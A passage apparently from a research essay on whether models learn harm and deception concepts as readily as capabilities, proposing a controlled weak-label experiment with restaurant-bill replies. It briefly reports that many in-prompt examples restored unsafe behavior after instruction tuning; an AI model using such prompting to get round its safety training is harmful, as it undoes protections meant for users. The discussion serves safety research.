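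Finally, tests that ask a model to label examples don't show how it will behave. The understanding of deception that a model needs to write a convincing liar would also help it label lies. Arora and colleagues found that enough examples in the prompt brought unsafe behavior back even after instruction tuning. Recognizing and doing are usually more closely linked for capability traits, although a model can recognize a correct proof that it couldn't write. If harmlessness ranks high, a developer can therefore expect to get labels about harm easily, but would still have to train the model to act on the concept and test whether it does.

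A cleaner comparison would put both concepts into the same texts. For example, an experimenter could write replies that split a restaurant bill, with right or wrong arithmetic and a civil or insulting tone, in all four combinations, so that the labels for correctness and harm are uncorrelated. The experimenter could make the insults subtler or the arithmetic simpler until people judge both equally well, then train one copy of a base model on weak labels for correctness and another on equally accurate weak labels for harm. If harm still needs fewer labels, easier items can't be the explanation. Insults are only one kind of harm, so the experiment would need repeating with lies, dangerous advice and breaches of privacy, and with capabilities other than arithmetic.
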